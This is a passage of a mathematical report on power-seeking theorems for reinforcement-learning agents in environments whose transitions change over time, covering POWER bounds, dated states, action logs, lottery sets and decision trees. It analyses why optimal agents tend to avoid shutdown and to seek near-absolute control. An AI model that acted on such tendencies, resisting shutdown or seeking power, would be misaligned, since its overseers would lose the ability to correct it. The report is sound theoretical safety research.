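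For example, suppose an agent in the right hall chooses between $R_1$ and $R_2$, and one step after it arrives, the environment moves it to the other room, where it stays forever. At $\gamma=1/2$, the first step has the same weight as all later steps combined, so both choices have the same visit distribution and the choice of room does not affect the agent's return. With independent uniform rewards, the hall's POWER is then 1/2 instead of 2/3. At any other discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, the distributions differ and each choice is uniquely best for some rewards. Strict results under drift must therefore be checked separately at each discount rate. The limit $\gamma\to1$ also needs separate treatment, since long-run averages may not exist.

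### Moves that the agent can undo

For rewards between $b$ and $c$, Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues bounds the POWER difference between mutually reachable states by $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$. The proof compares a state's POWER now with its POWER one step later. These are equal in a fixed environment but may differ when the transition function changes over time.

Suppose that at date $t$ an agent in $s'$ can move to $s$ with certainty. This is one of its options, so

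$$\mathrm{POWER}_t(s')\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}^*(s)\big]\;=\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[R(s)]+\gamma\,\mathrm{POWER}_{t+1}(s)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,b+\gamma\,\mathrm{POWER}_{t+1}(s).$$

Subtract both ends from $\mathrm{POWER}_t(s)$, which is at most $c$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_t(s)-\mathrm{POWER}_t(s')\;\le\;(1-\gamma)(c-b)+\gamma\big[\mathrm{POWER}_t(s)-\mathrm{POWER}_{t+1}(s)\big].$$

If the agent can also move from $s$ to $s'$ at date $t$, the same argument works with the states exchanged. Together the two inequalities give

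$$\big|\mathrm{POWER}_t(s)-\mathrm{POWER}_t(s')\big|\;\le\;(1-\gamma)(c-b)+\gamma\max_{x\in\{s,s'\}}\max\big\{0,\;\mathrm{POWER}_t(x)-\mathrm{POWER}_{t+1}(x)\big\}.$$

The new term is the larger of the two states' losses of POWER between dates $t$ and $t+1$. Gains in POWER do not add to it. If neither state loses more than $\delta$, the bound is $(1-\gamma)(c-b)+\gamma\delta$, which equals the published bound when $\delta=0$.

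Unlike the original term, the new one does not vanish as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose an agent in the right hall can also step back to the start, and the door to $R_2$ closes for good after date $t$. Let the rooms have independent uniform rewards and the other states reward 0, and let $\gamma$ approach 1. At date $t$, an agent in the right hall can still reach any of the three rooms, so the hall's POWER approaches 3/4. An agent at the start will reach the hall one step too late for $R_2$ and can choose between only two rooms, so the start's POWER approaches 2/3.

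The difference is 1/12. The hall's POWER also falls by 1/12 at the next date, from 3/4 to 2/3, so the bound holds with equality in the limit. Even a very patient agent loses access to a room because it is one reversible step away.

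## Rewriting a changing environment as a fixed one

A standard device turns an environment that changes on a known schedule into one that never changes: make the date part of the state. Write $T_t(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability of moving to $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ at date $t$. The new states are pairs $(s,t)$, and the new transition function is

$$\bar T\big((s',t+1)\mid(s,t),a\big)=T_t(s'\mid s,a).$$

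The transition function on state-date pairs is the same at every step because the date is one of its inputs. A stationary policy for the pairs is a date-dependent policy for the original states, so the best achievable return is the same in both versions. Either version therefore works for finding an optimal policy. But the power-seeking theorems count reward functions, and the dated version has far more of them. The calculations with dated rewards below are original to this report.

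### How many dated states there are

The theorems of Turner and colleagues require finitely many states. If the agent acts for $N$ dates, there are $N|\mathcal S|$ state-date pairs. If the changes repeat every $p$ dates, the agent needs to know only its position in the cycle, which gives $p|\mathcal S|$ pairs. If the changes stop at date $N$, a single label can cover "$N$ or later", which gives $(N+1)|\mathcal S|$ pairs.

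In all other cases the dated version is infinite. A clock with finitely many readings must eventually repeat, so a finite version exists only if the sequence of transition functions eventually repeats too. For example, if a door opens only on dates that are square numbers, the environment has just two transition functions, but no finite clock can track the openings because the gaps between them keep growing. With infinitely many pairs of state and date, a reward function can have an infinite orbit, and "at least as many" no longer has its ordinary meaning. Orbits under permutations of only the original states don't have this problem.

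### Rewards that depend on the date

In a finite dated MDP, every proposition of Turner and colleagues holds as they proved it, but the orbits now come from permuting rewards among state-date pairs. Three different rewards can be assigned to three rooms in $3!=6$ ways. Over ten dates, the three rooms give 30 pairs, and 30 different rewards can be assigned to them in $30!$ ways, about $2.7\times10^{32}$.

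Almost all of these reward functions depend on the date. Suppose we start from one that doesn't, giving the three rooms 10, 5 and 0 on all ten dates. Shuffling the thirty entries produces

$$\frac{30!}{(10!)^3}=5{,}550{,}996{,}791{,}340$$

different reward functions. Only six of them give each room the same reward on every date. A statement about most of this orbit could be false for all six.

The dated theorem can hold where its undated counterpart fails. Suppose the one-room/two-room example has no left hall, so that going left puts the agent in $L$ at once. At $\gamma=1/2$, an agent that goes right spends half of its remaining discounted time in the hall and half in a room. Left is therefore better when the reward of $L$ exceeds the average of the hall's reward and the better right-hand room's. There is no general tendency either way, because the direction that is optimal more often depends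 on the set of rewards. If the five states have rewards 10, 9, 7, 0 and 0, left is optimal in 32 of the 60 possible assignments and right in 28. But if one state has reward 1 and the others 0, right is optimal in three cases and left in one, with one tie.

We can now add the date to each state, using only the labels 0, 1 and "2 or later". Swapping $(L,1)$ with $(h_R,1)$, and $L$ with $R_1$ at the last label, turns the left-hand route into the route to $R_1$, so the copy condition holds and right tends to be optimal at every discount rate. Adding the date makes this previously false statement true because it changes which goals the statement covers.

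Something similar happens in the drifting example, where going right means staying in $R_1$ until forced to move permanently to $R_2$. With undated rewards, some orbits favoured left and others right, but with dated rewards every orbit splits evenly because we can swap the two routes date by date. The same swap works for any two routes through a deterministic environment once each state has a date, because each route then passes through exactly one state-date pair per date.

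One could keep the dated states and still insist on undated rewards, since the counting theorem of Turner and Tadepalli allows a restricted set of parameters as long as the permutations stay inside it. This brings back the original condition. If the states all have different rewards, a permutation $\phi$ of the pairs keeps those rewards undated only if it sends all the dates of one state to the dates of a single state. Let $\psi$ be the resulting permutation of the original states, and let $\sigma$ add up a visit distribution's entries over the dates. Then

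$$\sigma(\phi\cdot\bar{\mathbf f})=\psi\cdot\sigma(\bar{\mathbf f}),$$

so whenever $\phi$ gives a copy among the dated visit distributions, $\psi$ gives one among the undated ones. Adding the date has gained nothing for goals that don't mention it.

Dated rewards also change the value of a choice. Suppose an agent in the right hall picks one of two rooms and stays there for ten equally weighted dates. If each room has one uniform reward for all ten dates, the better room averages 2/3 per date. If each room draws a new, independent reward for every date, high and low rewards largely cancel out, and the better room averages only about 0.55. An agent that could change rooms on every date would still average 2/3. So with independent dated rewards, POWER mostly measures the freedom to keep moving, and a permanent choice between rooms adds little to it. The probability that right is optimal (with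 equal halls) remains 2/3, but the choice makes much less difference to the agent's average reward.

Some real goals depend on the time, such as being in a certain room at noon. But most of the goals counted are strange ones that assign unrelated values to the same room from one moment to the next.

### Logging the agent's actions

In an online exchange with Turner, a critic of the theorems enlarged the state much further by adding a log of every action so far, so different action sequences never lead to the same state. If the agent has the same number of actions in every state, the state graph becomes a tree that branches equally at every point. If the logged states' rewards are also drawn independently from a single distribution, POWER is the same in every state, because each state has an identical tree ahead of it.

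The critic thought the real world might already be like this. If physics is deterministic and reversible, one could work out the agent's past actions from a complete description of the present, except where several actions would have had the same effect. The critic also argued that a small log that influences nothing else surely can't eliminate instrumental convergence, so if it makes POWER equal everywhere, POWER must be missing something.

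Turner agreed that POWER is equal across the tree, but thought this was the right answer for goals that can reward any logged states. Such goals can make any sequence of actions optimal, for example by giving reward 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. Reward functions carried over from the original environment do not depend on the log, so they make the same actions optimal as before. If avoiding shutdown was optimal for most of them before the log was added, it still is.

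Turner also objected that the log keeps recording the agent's choices even after something has destroyed the agent, which a security camera would not do. The critic replied that the agent could instead be a robot locked in a small box, where it can still act and leave traces but has no influence outside. The critic also suggested giving simpler reward functions more weight, since few of those that depend on the log have short descriptions. Turner doubted that this would work, because many simple reward functions do depend on the log, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

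The dispute is over which reward functions should count, not over the mathematics. Suppose the agent in the one-room/two-room example has two buttons, which do nothing once it is in a room. Ten steps after its first move, there are 1,024 possible logs on the left and 1,024 on the right. If every logged state has an independent reward, left and right are equally likely to be optimal. If rewards don't depend on the log and the halls have equal rewards, right is optimal with probability 2/3.

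Adding a log also turns a changing environment into a fixed one, because the log's length gives the time step. But once the log is added, a deterministic environment whose doors open and close has a state graph of the same shape as one whose doors never move. The two then differ only in their rewards, and if the rewards can vary freely, the theorems give the same results for both.

### Theorems about sets of lotteries

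A different way to deal with changing transitions is to leave them out of the theorem. Turner (2021), in *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, argues that the theorems "were never about MDPs". They compare finite sets of vectors, and a vector can be any lottery over outcomes, with one probability for each outcome. Let $C$ contain every lottery the agent can bring about, and let $A$ be part of $C$. For utility functions $\mathbf u$ with distribution $\mathcal D$, the probability that the best lottery in $A$ is optimal is

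$$p_{\mathcal D}(A\ge C)=\mathbb P_{\mathbf u\sim\mathcal D}\Big(\max_{\mathbf a\in A}\mathbf a^\top\mathbf u\;\ge\;\max_{\mathbf c\in C}\mathbf c^\top\mathbf u\Big).$$

Turner applies this to environments in which each observation may depend on all earlier actions and observations, up to a finite horizon. Such an environment can follow a different rule at every step, so a changing transition function needs no special treatment.

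In Turner's main example, an agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies" and its later actions have no effect on what it sees, so only one observation history is possible. If it flips the second pixel instead, it has 10,000 choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, which gives $10{,}000^{49}=10^{196}$ possible histories. We can swap the single history after death with any of these. So for every utility function over observation histories, at least a fraction $10^{196}/(10^{196}+1)$ of its permuted versions rank flipping the second pixel at least as high as dying.

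Drift changes only the number of histories. If the image froze for ten of the later steps regardless of the agent's actions, $10^{156}$ histories would remain. When observations are deterministic, each option is a single history with probability 1, and a permutation can swap any history with any other. The copy condition then holds whenever the larger set has at least as many histories as the smaller one.

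Turner also considers a first move that limits the agent to two pixels instead of killing it. This leaves $2^{49}$ histories, about $5.6\times10^{14}$, and Turner concludes that the unrestricted set contains at least $10^{182}$ copies of the restricted one. That figure is too large because Turner rounded $2^{49}$ down to $10^{14}$ before dividing by it. The correct number is about $1.8\times10^{181}$.

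The strength of the tendency depends on what the utility function can distinguish. Turner compares three cases for a smaller, two-by-two-pixel image, again over 50 steps.

| Utility depends on | Options after death | Options after survival | Share of each orbit that ranks survival at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| observation history | 1 | $4^{49}\approx3\times10^{29}$ | all but about 1 in $3\times10^{29}$, at least |
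| final state (average reward) | 1 | 8 | at least 8/9 |
| actions and observations | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | at least 1/2, with strict preferences split evenly |

In the middle row, the agent stays in its final state forever, so the average reward depends only on that state. Turner counts 16 final images after survival and gives a share of 16/17. This report's correction is that only eight of those images are possible, because every action flips exactly one pixel and the number of changed pixels after 50 flips must therefore be even. The tendency remains, but is far weaker than for utilities over observation histories.

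The tendency disappears in the bottom row. Even a dead agent can keep choosing different actions, and a utility function over action histories can value each sequence differently. Equally many sequences follow either first move, so we can swap the two sets, and neither move tends to be better. Turner notes that full observability and time-reversible dynamics together lead to much the same situation, because every action history then ends in a different world state, as in the logged tree.

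If an agent can move freely among three rooms on ten dates, its utility function could be defined over the 3 rooms, the 30 room-date pairs or the $3^{10}=59{,}049$ histories. Each larger domain allows more elaborate goals and makes symmetries easier to find. But a theorem about most utility functions over the 59,049 histories gives little information about an agent that simply prefers one room to another.

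In 2023 Turner added a note to the post, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that trained systems don't follow optimal policies and that reward functions are not goals.

### Decision rules that see only expected utilities

Theorem A.13 of Turner and Tadepalli combines this generality with their results on agents that don't optimise. It covers any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities and number of the available lotteries. The $n$-fold tendency towards $B$ follows if $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and each permutation $\phi_i$, which maps $A$ onto the copy $B_i$, leaves the other copies and the full menu $C$ unchanged as sets. These are the same conditions as for Boltzmann choice, satisficing and the other rules on their list. We write $p(X\mid\mathbf u)$ for the probability that the rule picks a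 lottery in $X$.

The pairing proof from the previous section still works if we replace the values of the best options with these probabilities, so each $\phi_i$ turns a utility function that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. This gives $n$ utility functions that favour $B$ for each one that favours $A$, but we have to check that we haven't counted any of them twice.

Suppose $\phi_i\mathbf u=\phi_j\mathbf u'$ for two different permutations, where $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf u'$ both favour $A$. The probability of picking from $B_j$ under this shared utility function is $p(A\mid\mathbf u')$, because $\phi_j$ maps $A$ to $B_j$. It is also $p(B_j\mid\mathbf u)$, because $\phi_i$ leaves $B_j$ alone. Since $B_j$ is part of $B$ and $\mathbf u$ favours $A$, $p(B_j\mid\mathbf u)<p(A\mid\mathbf u)$, so $p(A\mid\mathbf u')<p(A\mid\mathbf u)$. Exchanging the roles of $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf u'$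 gives the opposite inequality, a contradiction.

As before, a changing environment affects only which lotteries are on the menu.

### Decision trees

Tarsney achieves similar generality with a different model, in which an agent moves through a finite decision tree of choice nodes, chance nodes and final outcomes. Each branch can have its own dynamics, so a tree can include a door that opens on one date and never again. Tarsney sees the reinforcement-learning theorems' assumption of a discounted sum of rewards as a limitation. In his framework, the agent maximises expected utility, and the utility function can be any function over a finite set of at least three outcomes.

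From each node $\tau$, the agent can bring about any lottery in a set $\mathcal L(\tau)$. This set contains all mixtures of its members, because the agent may randomise. The agent's utility function is drawn from an unknown distribution that is symmetric, as before. The distribution also gives positive probability to every region of possible utility functions that has positive volume, and probability zero to complete indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two moves picks one at random.

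A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if such an agent, choosing between any two positions that the ranking compares, is at least as likely to take the higher one as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes the higher one with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

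Tarsney then proposes four ways in which a position $\tau$ could offer more power than $\tau'$.

| Relation | $\tau$ offers more power than $\tau'$ when | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| inclusion | $\mathcal L(\tau)$ contains all of $\mathcal L(\tau')$ and more | strict |
| interiority | $\mathcal L(\tau')$ lies in the interior of $\mathcal L(\tau)$ | absolute |
| permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after a permutation of the outcomes in $\mathcal L(\tau')$ | weak |
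| permuted interiority | interiority holds after such a permutation | strict |

With inclusion, the agent never loses by taking the larger set, and for some utility functions it strictly prefers one of the extra lotteries. With interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent strictly prefers the larger set, because it can take its favourite lottery from the smaller set and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

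Survival is a case of inclusion if we idealise a little. A destroyed agent faces a single lottery, and a surviving agent might be able to produce the same lottery by doing nothing. In a changing environment, this also requires that later events are the same whether the agent is idle or destroyed. Gaining free information is also a case of inclusion, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

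These two relations can rarely rank real choices, because most actions rule out some outcome. In the one-room/two-room example, going right rules out room $L$, so inclusion can't rank left and right. Permuted inclusion can rank them, because swapping $L$ with $R_1$ puts the left-hand lottery among the right-hand ones. Permuted interiority doesn't hold, because the mixtures of $R_1$ and $R_2$ form a line segment, which has no interior within the triangle of all lotteries over the three rooms. The general theorems therefore guarantee only that going right is at least as likely as going left, although the probability of going right is 2/3 when ties have probability zero.

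Tarsney shows with an example why permuted inclusion guarantees no more than that. Going up gives outcomes $o_1,o_2,o_3$ with probabilities $(\frac12,\frac13,\frac16)$. Going down offers a choice between $(\frac13,\frac12,\frac16)$ and $(\frac16,\frac23,\frac16)$. Swapping $o_1$ and $o_2$ turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so down has more power. But up is better whenever $o_1$ has higher utility than $o_2$, and down is better whenever $o_2$ has higher utility, so the extra lottery never changes which move is better. The counterexample to the strict part of Theorem 6.13 in the previous section works the same way.

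### Positions that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are $n$ outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and gets each of the others with probability $1/(n-1)$. In the other, it can raise any single outcome to probability $3/(n+2)$ and gets each of the others with probability $1/(n+2)$.

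With three rooms, one position lets the agent avoid a room of its choice and have an even chance of the other two. The other position lets it get its favourite room with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5. If two rooms are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, the first position gives an expected utility of 1 and the second gives 4/5. If one room is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, the first gives 1/2 and the second gives 3/5. These results don't depend on which room is which, so a symmetric distribution can make either position almost certain to be chosen by putting nearly all its weight near one of these two kinds of utility function. Whichever position we call more powerful, some permitted distribution makes the agent more likely to choose the other.

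Tarsney mentions one natural measure that does rank everything. It takes the agent's greatest probability of bringing about each event (set of outcomes) and averages over all events. In the three-room case, we calculate that avoiding scores 0.6875 and favouring scores 0.65. Yet an agent that cares about only one room will favour it. POWER also ranks every pair of states, but only once we fix a distribution of reward functions.

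Drift can create unrankable pairs without any randomness. The two moves in the drifting example form such a pair if we treat each room's share of the time as a probability. Reward distributions concentrated near 10, 9 and 0, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, make left optimal with probability close to 2/3. Distributions concentrated near 10, 1 and 0 do the same for right, so no convergent notion of power can rank the two moves.

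The results are more informative near the extreme that Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than this. Because expected utilities change continuously with the available lotteries, near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is a better guide to how agents behave when they have a good chance of such control than when they have many rivals and seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

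In a changing environment, the set of lotteries at a node already accounts for every later change in the tree. So temporary control is absolute only if the agent can use it to guarantee any final outcome it chooses before a later change removes its options.

### Where the symmetry requirement goes

None of these frameworks includes a condition on the transition function. Applying them to a particular environment still requires finding a suitable permutation, and whether one exists can depend on what counts as an outcome. In the drifting example, one exists under some definitions of an outcome but not others.

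| What counts as an outcome | Left | Right | Does a permutation swap them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| discounted time in each room | all in $L$ | half in $R_1$, half in $R_2$ | no |
| the final room | $L$ | $R_2$ | yes |
| the whole history | one history | another history | yes |

Each row describes a different kind of agent. An agent that cares only about the final room, as one maximising long-run average reward would here, can ignore its stay in $R_1$. With ordinary discounted rewards, that stay affects the agent's total reward, so the symmetry doesn't hold. Treating whole histories as outcomes restores the symmetry, because the agent can then value any sequence of rooms in any way.

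When transitions are random, comparing whole histories does not always satisfy the theorems' similarity condition. Suppose one first move turns on a light that is orange or purple with equal probability, and another turns on a light that is red, green or blue with equal probability. No permutation can turn a lottery over two histories into a lottery over three. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to meet, and random drift easily produces mismatched lotteries like these.

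## Counting reachable options when routes open and close

Suppose the agent knows in advance when each route will open and close. A room may be reachable today but not tomorrow, so it is unclear which states count as options. We can count the states the agent could reach if nothing changed from now on, or the states it can reach given the coming changes. The two counts can differ, and both can fail to identify the first move that most reward functions favour. Calculations and proofs in this section are original unless credited to a source.

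### Two counts

The snapshot count is the number of states the agent could reach if the current transition function never changed. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the snapshot of a changing MDP as the fixed MDP with the transitions and rewards of one date. The snapshot is only guaranteed to match the real environment on that date. An agent that plans with snapshots knows the current transitions and rewards but has no information about future ones.

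The time-respecting count includes only states the agent can reach by routes that are open when it uses them. The idea comes from research on temporal graphs, which are networks whose links exist only at certain times. *Recognizing and Realizing Temporal Reachability Graphs* (2025) defines a strict temporal path as a route whose links are present at strictly increasing time steps. This definition suits an MDP, where the agent makes one transition per step. But a traveller in a temporal graph can wait at a node until a link appears, while an agent in an MDP can wait only if some action keeps it in the same state.

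The time-respecting count is the number of different states on a series of lists, one for each date. The first list contains only the agent's current state. Each later list contains every state that some action could lead to from a state on the previous list.

Suppose the door to $R_2$ is open at date 0, when the agent is at the start, but closes for good before the agent reaches the right hall at date 1. The snapshot count at date 0 includes two rooms on the right, but the time-respecting count includes only one. If the door is instead closed at date 0 and opens before date 1, the snapshot count includes one room and the time-respecting count includes two. The snapshot count can therefore be higher or lower than the time-respecting count.

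A map of every route that is ever open gives an upper bound on both counts. *Assigning times to minimise reachability in temporal graphs* (2018) states this for the time-respecting count in temporal graphs. The bound can be loose. In an example from *Graph Metrics for Temporal Networks* (2013), the combined map shows several paths from node 1 to node 5, but nobody can travel any of them because they all go through node 2 or node 4, and node 1 connects to those nodes only after their contact with node 5 has ended.

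Reachability is also no longer transitive, as *Diameter Shortcut Sets on Temporal Graphs* (2025) points out. In a fixed environment, an agent that can reach the right hall can also reach everything reachable from there. This fails when the door to $R_2$ closes before date 1. At date 0, an agent at the start can get to the right hall, and an agent in the right hall can get to $R_2$, but an agent at the start can't get to $R_2$. *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) notes that a connection that exists now need not exist later. The time-respecting count therefore depends on both the state and the date.

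### A room that closes

Now suppose $R_2$ stays open long enough for the agent to enter. The agent can spend $k$ steps there, after which $R_2$ closes and the agent moves to $R_1$ permanently. An agent that chooses $R_1$ at the start stays in $R_1$, and an agent that goes left stays in $L$.

Write $w=1-\gamma^k$ for the share of the discounted time in rooms that falls before the closure. At $\gamma=0.99$, $w$ is about 0.096 for $k=10$ and 0.634 for $k=100$. Leaving out the start and the halls, the agent's options are

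$$\text{left: }\mathbf e_L;\qquad \text{right: }\mathbf e_{R_1}\ \text{ or }\ w\,\mathbf e_{R_2}+(1-w)\,\mathbf e_{R_1}.$$

If the halls have equal rewards, going right is worth $R(R_1)+w\max\{0,R(R_2)-R(R_1)\}$ per unit of discounted time in the rooms. If the room rewards are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, the expected value is $\frac12+\frac w6$. This is also the probability that going right is optimal, because the reward of $L$ falls below any $v$ in $[0,1]$ with probability $v$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the probability is about 0.516 for $k=10$ and 0.606 for $k=100$, compared with 2/3 when $R_2$ never closes.

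Both counts give two rooms on the right and one on the left at date 0, whether $R_2$ stays open for one step or a million. Greater patience now makes the side with more rooms less likely to be optimal. With $k=10$, right is optimal with probability 0.609 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.516 at $\gamma=0.99$, because the ten steps in $R_2$ matter less to an agent that gives more weight to the distant future.

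To see what happens within an orbit, give the rooms three rewards $a>b>c$.

| Reward of $L$ | Reward of $R_1$ | Reward of $R_2$ | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | left |
| $a$ | $c$ | $b$ | left |
| $b$ | $a$ | $c$ | right |
| $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | right |
| $c$ | $b$ | $a$ | right |
| $b$ | $c$ | $a$ | right if $w>\frac{b-c}{a-c}$, left if $w$ is smaller |

Only the last row depends on $k$. In that row, the agent chooses between a mediocre room forever and the best room for a while, followed by the worst. The orbit splits 4 to 2 in favour of right if $w$ exceeds $(b-c)/(a-c)$, and 3 to 3 if $w$ is smaller. At $\gamma=0.99$, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 give the 4 to 2 split if $R_2$ stays open for at least 11 steps. The minimum rises to 69 steps for rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and to 230 for rewards of 10, 9 and 0.

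The weak tendency still holds because swapping $L$ with $R_1$ (and the two halls with each other) still turns the left-hand option into one on the right. This is true at every discount rate, even when the halls' rewards are also permuted. The two-fold tendency fails because it also requires swapping $L$ with $R_2$, which would turn a permanent stay in $L$ into a permanent stay in $R_2$, and that is no longer possible.

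### A room that opens as another closes

Suppose that when $R_2$ closes, a second room, $L_2$, opens on the left. An agent in $L$ then chooses once between staying there and moving to $L_2$ for good. The right-hand options are the same as before, and the left-hand options are now

$$\mathbf e_L\quad\text{or}\quad w\,\mathbf e_L+(1-w)\,\mathbf e_{L_2}.$$

At date 0, the snapshot count is two rooms on the right and one on the left. The time-respecting count is two on each side. But the orbit tendency favours left when $w<\frac12$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ holds whenever the change comes within 68 steps.

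For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four rooms. With $k=10$ and equal halls, left is optimal in 16 of them and right in 8. If the agent goes left, it can spend about 90% of the discounted time in the better of $L$ and $L_2$, but if it goes right, it has to spend that time in $R_1$.

The table compares the measures at $\gamma=0.99$ with independent uniform rewards. The last two rows also assume that the halls have equal rewards.

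| Measure | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot count of rooms at date 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Time-respecting count of rooms | 2 | 2 |
| POWER of the hall, $k=10$ | 0.651 | 0.516 |
| POWER of the hall, $k=100$ | 0.561 | 0.606 |
| Probability that the move is optimal, $k=10$ | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Probability that the move is optimal, $k=100$ | 0.45 | 0.55 |

An agent that plans with the snapshot at date 0 would instead treat three rooms as permanent. Two of them are on the right, so it would go right with probability 2/3 whatever the value of $k$. The snapshot count therefore describes what this agent tends to do, but not what is best for it.

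### The convex-hull condition

The copy condition does not explain the tendency towards left. Any permutation that maps the right-hand options into the left-hand ones must send $R_1$ to $L$, since $L$ is the only room on the left where the agent can spend all its time. The other right-hand option then becomes spending a share $1-w$ of the time in $L$ and $w$ in a second room. On the left, the agent can only spend $w$ in $L$ and $1-w$ in a second room, so the two match only when $w=\frac12$.

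The proof still works, because it needs less than an exact copy. The convex hull of a set of vectors, $\operatorname{conv}(B)$, contains all their weighted averages. Let $\phi$ be a permutation of the states that is its own inverse, and suppose that

$$\phi\cdot A\subseteq\operatorname{conv}(B).$$

An average of several options is never worth more than the best of them, so for every reward vector $\mathbf u$,

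$$M_{\phi\cdot A}(\mathbf u)\;\le\;\max_{\mathbf x\in\operatorname{conv}(B)}\mathbf x^\top\mathbf u\;=\;M_B(\mathbf u).$$

The pairing proof uses the copy only to establish this inequality, so the orbit tendency towards $B$ follows. If there are options outside $A$ and $B$, we still need the earlier condition that they don't interfere.

In the example, let $\phi$ swap $L$ with $R_1$, $L_2$ with $R_2$, and the two halls with each other. The mirror image of the temporary stay in $R_2$ is then

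$$w\,\mathbf e_{L_2}+(1-w)\,\mathbf e_L,$$

which lies between the two left-hand options whenever $w\le\frac12$. An agent that goes left and moves to $L_2$ with probability $w/(1-w)$ has exactly this visit distribution on average. For $k=10$ that probability is about 0.106. When $w>\frac12$ the same swap puts the left-hand options inside the hull of the right-hand ones, so the tendency favours right. At $w=\frac12$ every orbit splits evenly.

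No weaker condition would give the inequality for every reward function. If some vector in $\phi\cdot A$ lay outside the hull of $B$, a plane would separate the vector from the hull, and a reward function pointing across that plane toward the vector would assign it a higher value than anything in $B$. This argument assumes that $B$ is closed and bounded, as sets of visit distributions are when $\gamma<1$. Tarsney's permuted inclusion already has this form, since his sets of lotteries contain all their mixtures.

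The hull also describes what the agent can do if it may randomise. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes the visit distributions available from a state of a fixed MDP as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Under drift, the set of available distributions is still convex, because the agent can choose at random between two policies at the start. But the set can have infinitely many corners, as in the earlier example where the agent could gamble at every date.

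### Counting date by date

POWER depends on when an option is available and for how long. Suppose an agent in $R_1$ can move to $R_2$ after $m$ more steps, and must return to $R_1$ for good $k$ steps later. If the two rewards are independent and uniform, its POWER is

$$\frac12+\frac{\gamma^m(1-\gamma^k)}{6}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, ten steps of access add 0.016 if they begin immediately and 0.006 if they begin after a hundred steps. Permanent access that begins after a hundred steps adds 0.061.

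Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, relates POWER to a separate count for each future step. For independent rewards from a common distribution $X$ on $[0,1]$, Turner shows that POWER is at most what an agent would get by occupying the best state within reach at every step. The same argument works when transitions change, because it never compares the transition functions of different dates. Let $n_j$ be the number of states that an agent in $s$ at date $t$ could occupy $j$ steps later, by routes that are open when it uses them. Then

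$$\mathrm{POWER}_t(s,\gamma)\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{j-1}\,\mathbb E\big[\max\text{ of }n_j\text{ draws from }X\big].$$

For uniform rewards, the expected maximum of $n$ draws is $n/(n+1)$. The right hall with the closing room has $n_j=2$ for the first $k$ steps and $n_j=1$ afterwards, so the bound is $\frac23w+\frac12(1-w)=\frac12+\frac w6$. This equals the hall's POWER. The bound is also exact for the left hall when $L_2$ opens.

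Turner proves that the bound is exact in fixed deterministic environments where, at each step, the states the agent might be in either all lead to the same set of next states or are all states it can never leave. In one example from the thesis, the agent chooses between two states at the first step and among three at the second, then has no further choices. With uniformly distributed rewards, its POWER is $(1-\gamma)(\frac23+\frac34\gamma)+\frac12\gamma^2$.

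Many short-lived options can give an agent less POWER than two permanent ones. Suppose a hall leads to 1,000 rooms, all of which close after ten steps and send the agent to the same cellar permanently. At $\gamma=0.99$ and with uniform rewards, this hall has POWER 0.548, while a hall that leads to two permanent rooms has POWER 0.667. Even with infinitely many rooms, the first hall would not exceed 0.548, because the agent still spends 90% of its discounted time in the cellar.

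The bound is not always exact, because it ignores how choices at different steps are linked. In the earlier example where the environment switches the agent to the other right-hand room after one step, the agent can reach two rooms at every step, so the bound is 2/3 for uniform rewards. But the hall's POWER at $\gamma=\frac12$ is 1/2, because the agent can be in the better room first or later, but not both.

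### Two conjectures about reachable states

An upper bound on POWER can't show that an agent with many reachable states has much of it. For that we need a lower bound, and Turner offers two as conjectures. The first, F.209, concerns a set $S_t$ of states that the agent can be sure of reaching in exactly $t$ steps and can't reach in any other number of steps:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)\;\ge\;\big(1-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}\big)\,\mathbb E[X]+(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\big[\max\text{ of }|S_t|\text{ draws from }X\big].$$

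The agent can at least pick the best of these states at step $t$ and get an average reward the rest of the time.

For independent, identically distributed rewards, this conjecture has a short proof. Suppose the agent looks only at the rewards of the states in $S_t$ and goes to the best one. At step $t$ it receives the maximum of $|S_t|$ draws. At every other step it is outside $S_t$, where rewards are independent of those that determined its route, so its expected reward is $\mathbb E[X]$. The discounted sum of these expected rewards is the right-hand side, and an optimal policy does at least as well.

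The proof also works for known drift if we define $S_t$ as the set of states that the agent can be sure of occupying on one particular date and can't occupy on any other future date. But the guarantee is small because it improves on the average reward at only one step, and at $\gamma=0.99$ no single step has more than 1% of the total weight.

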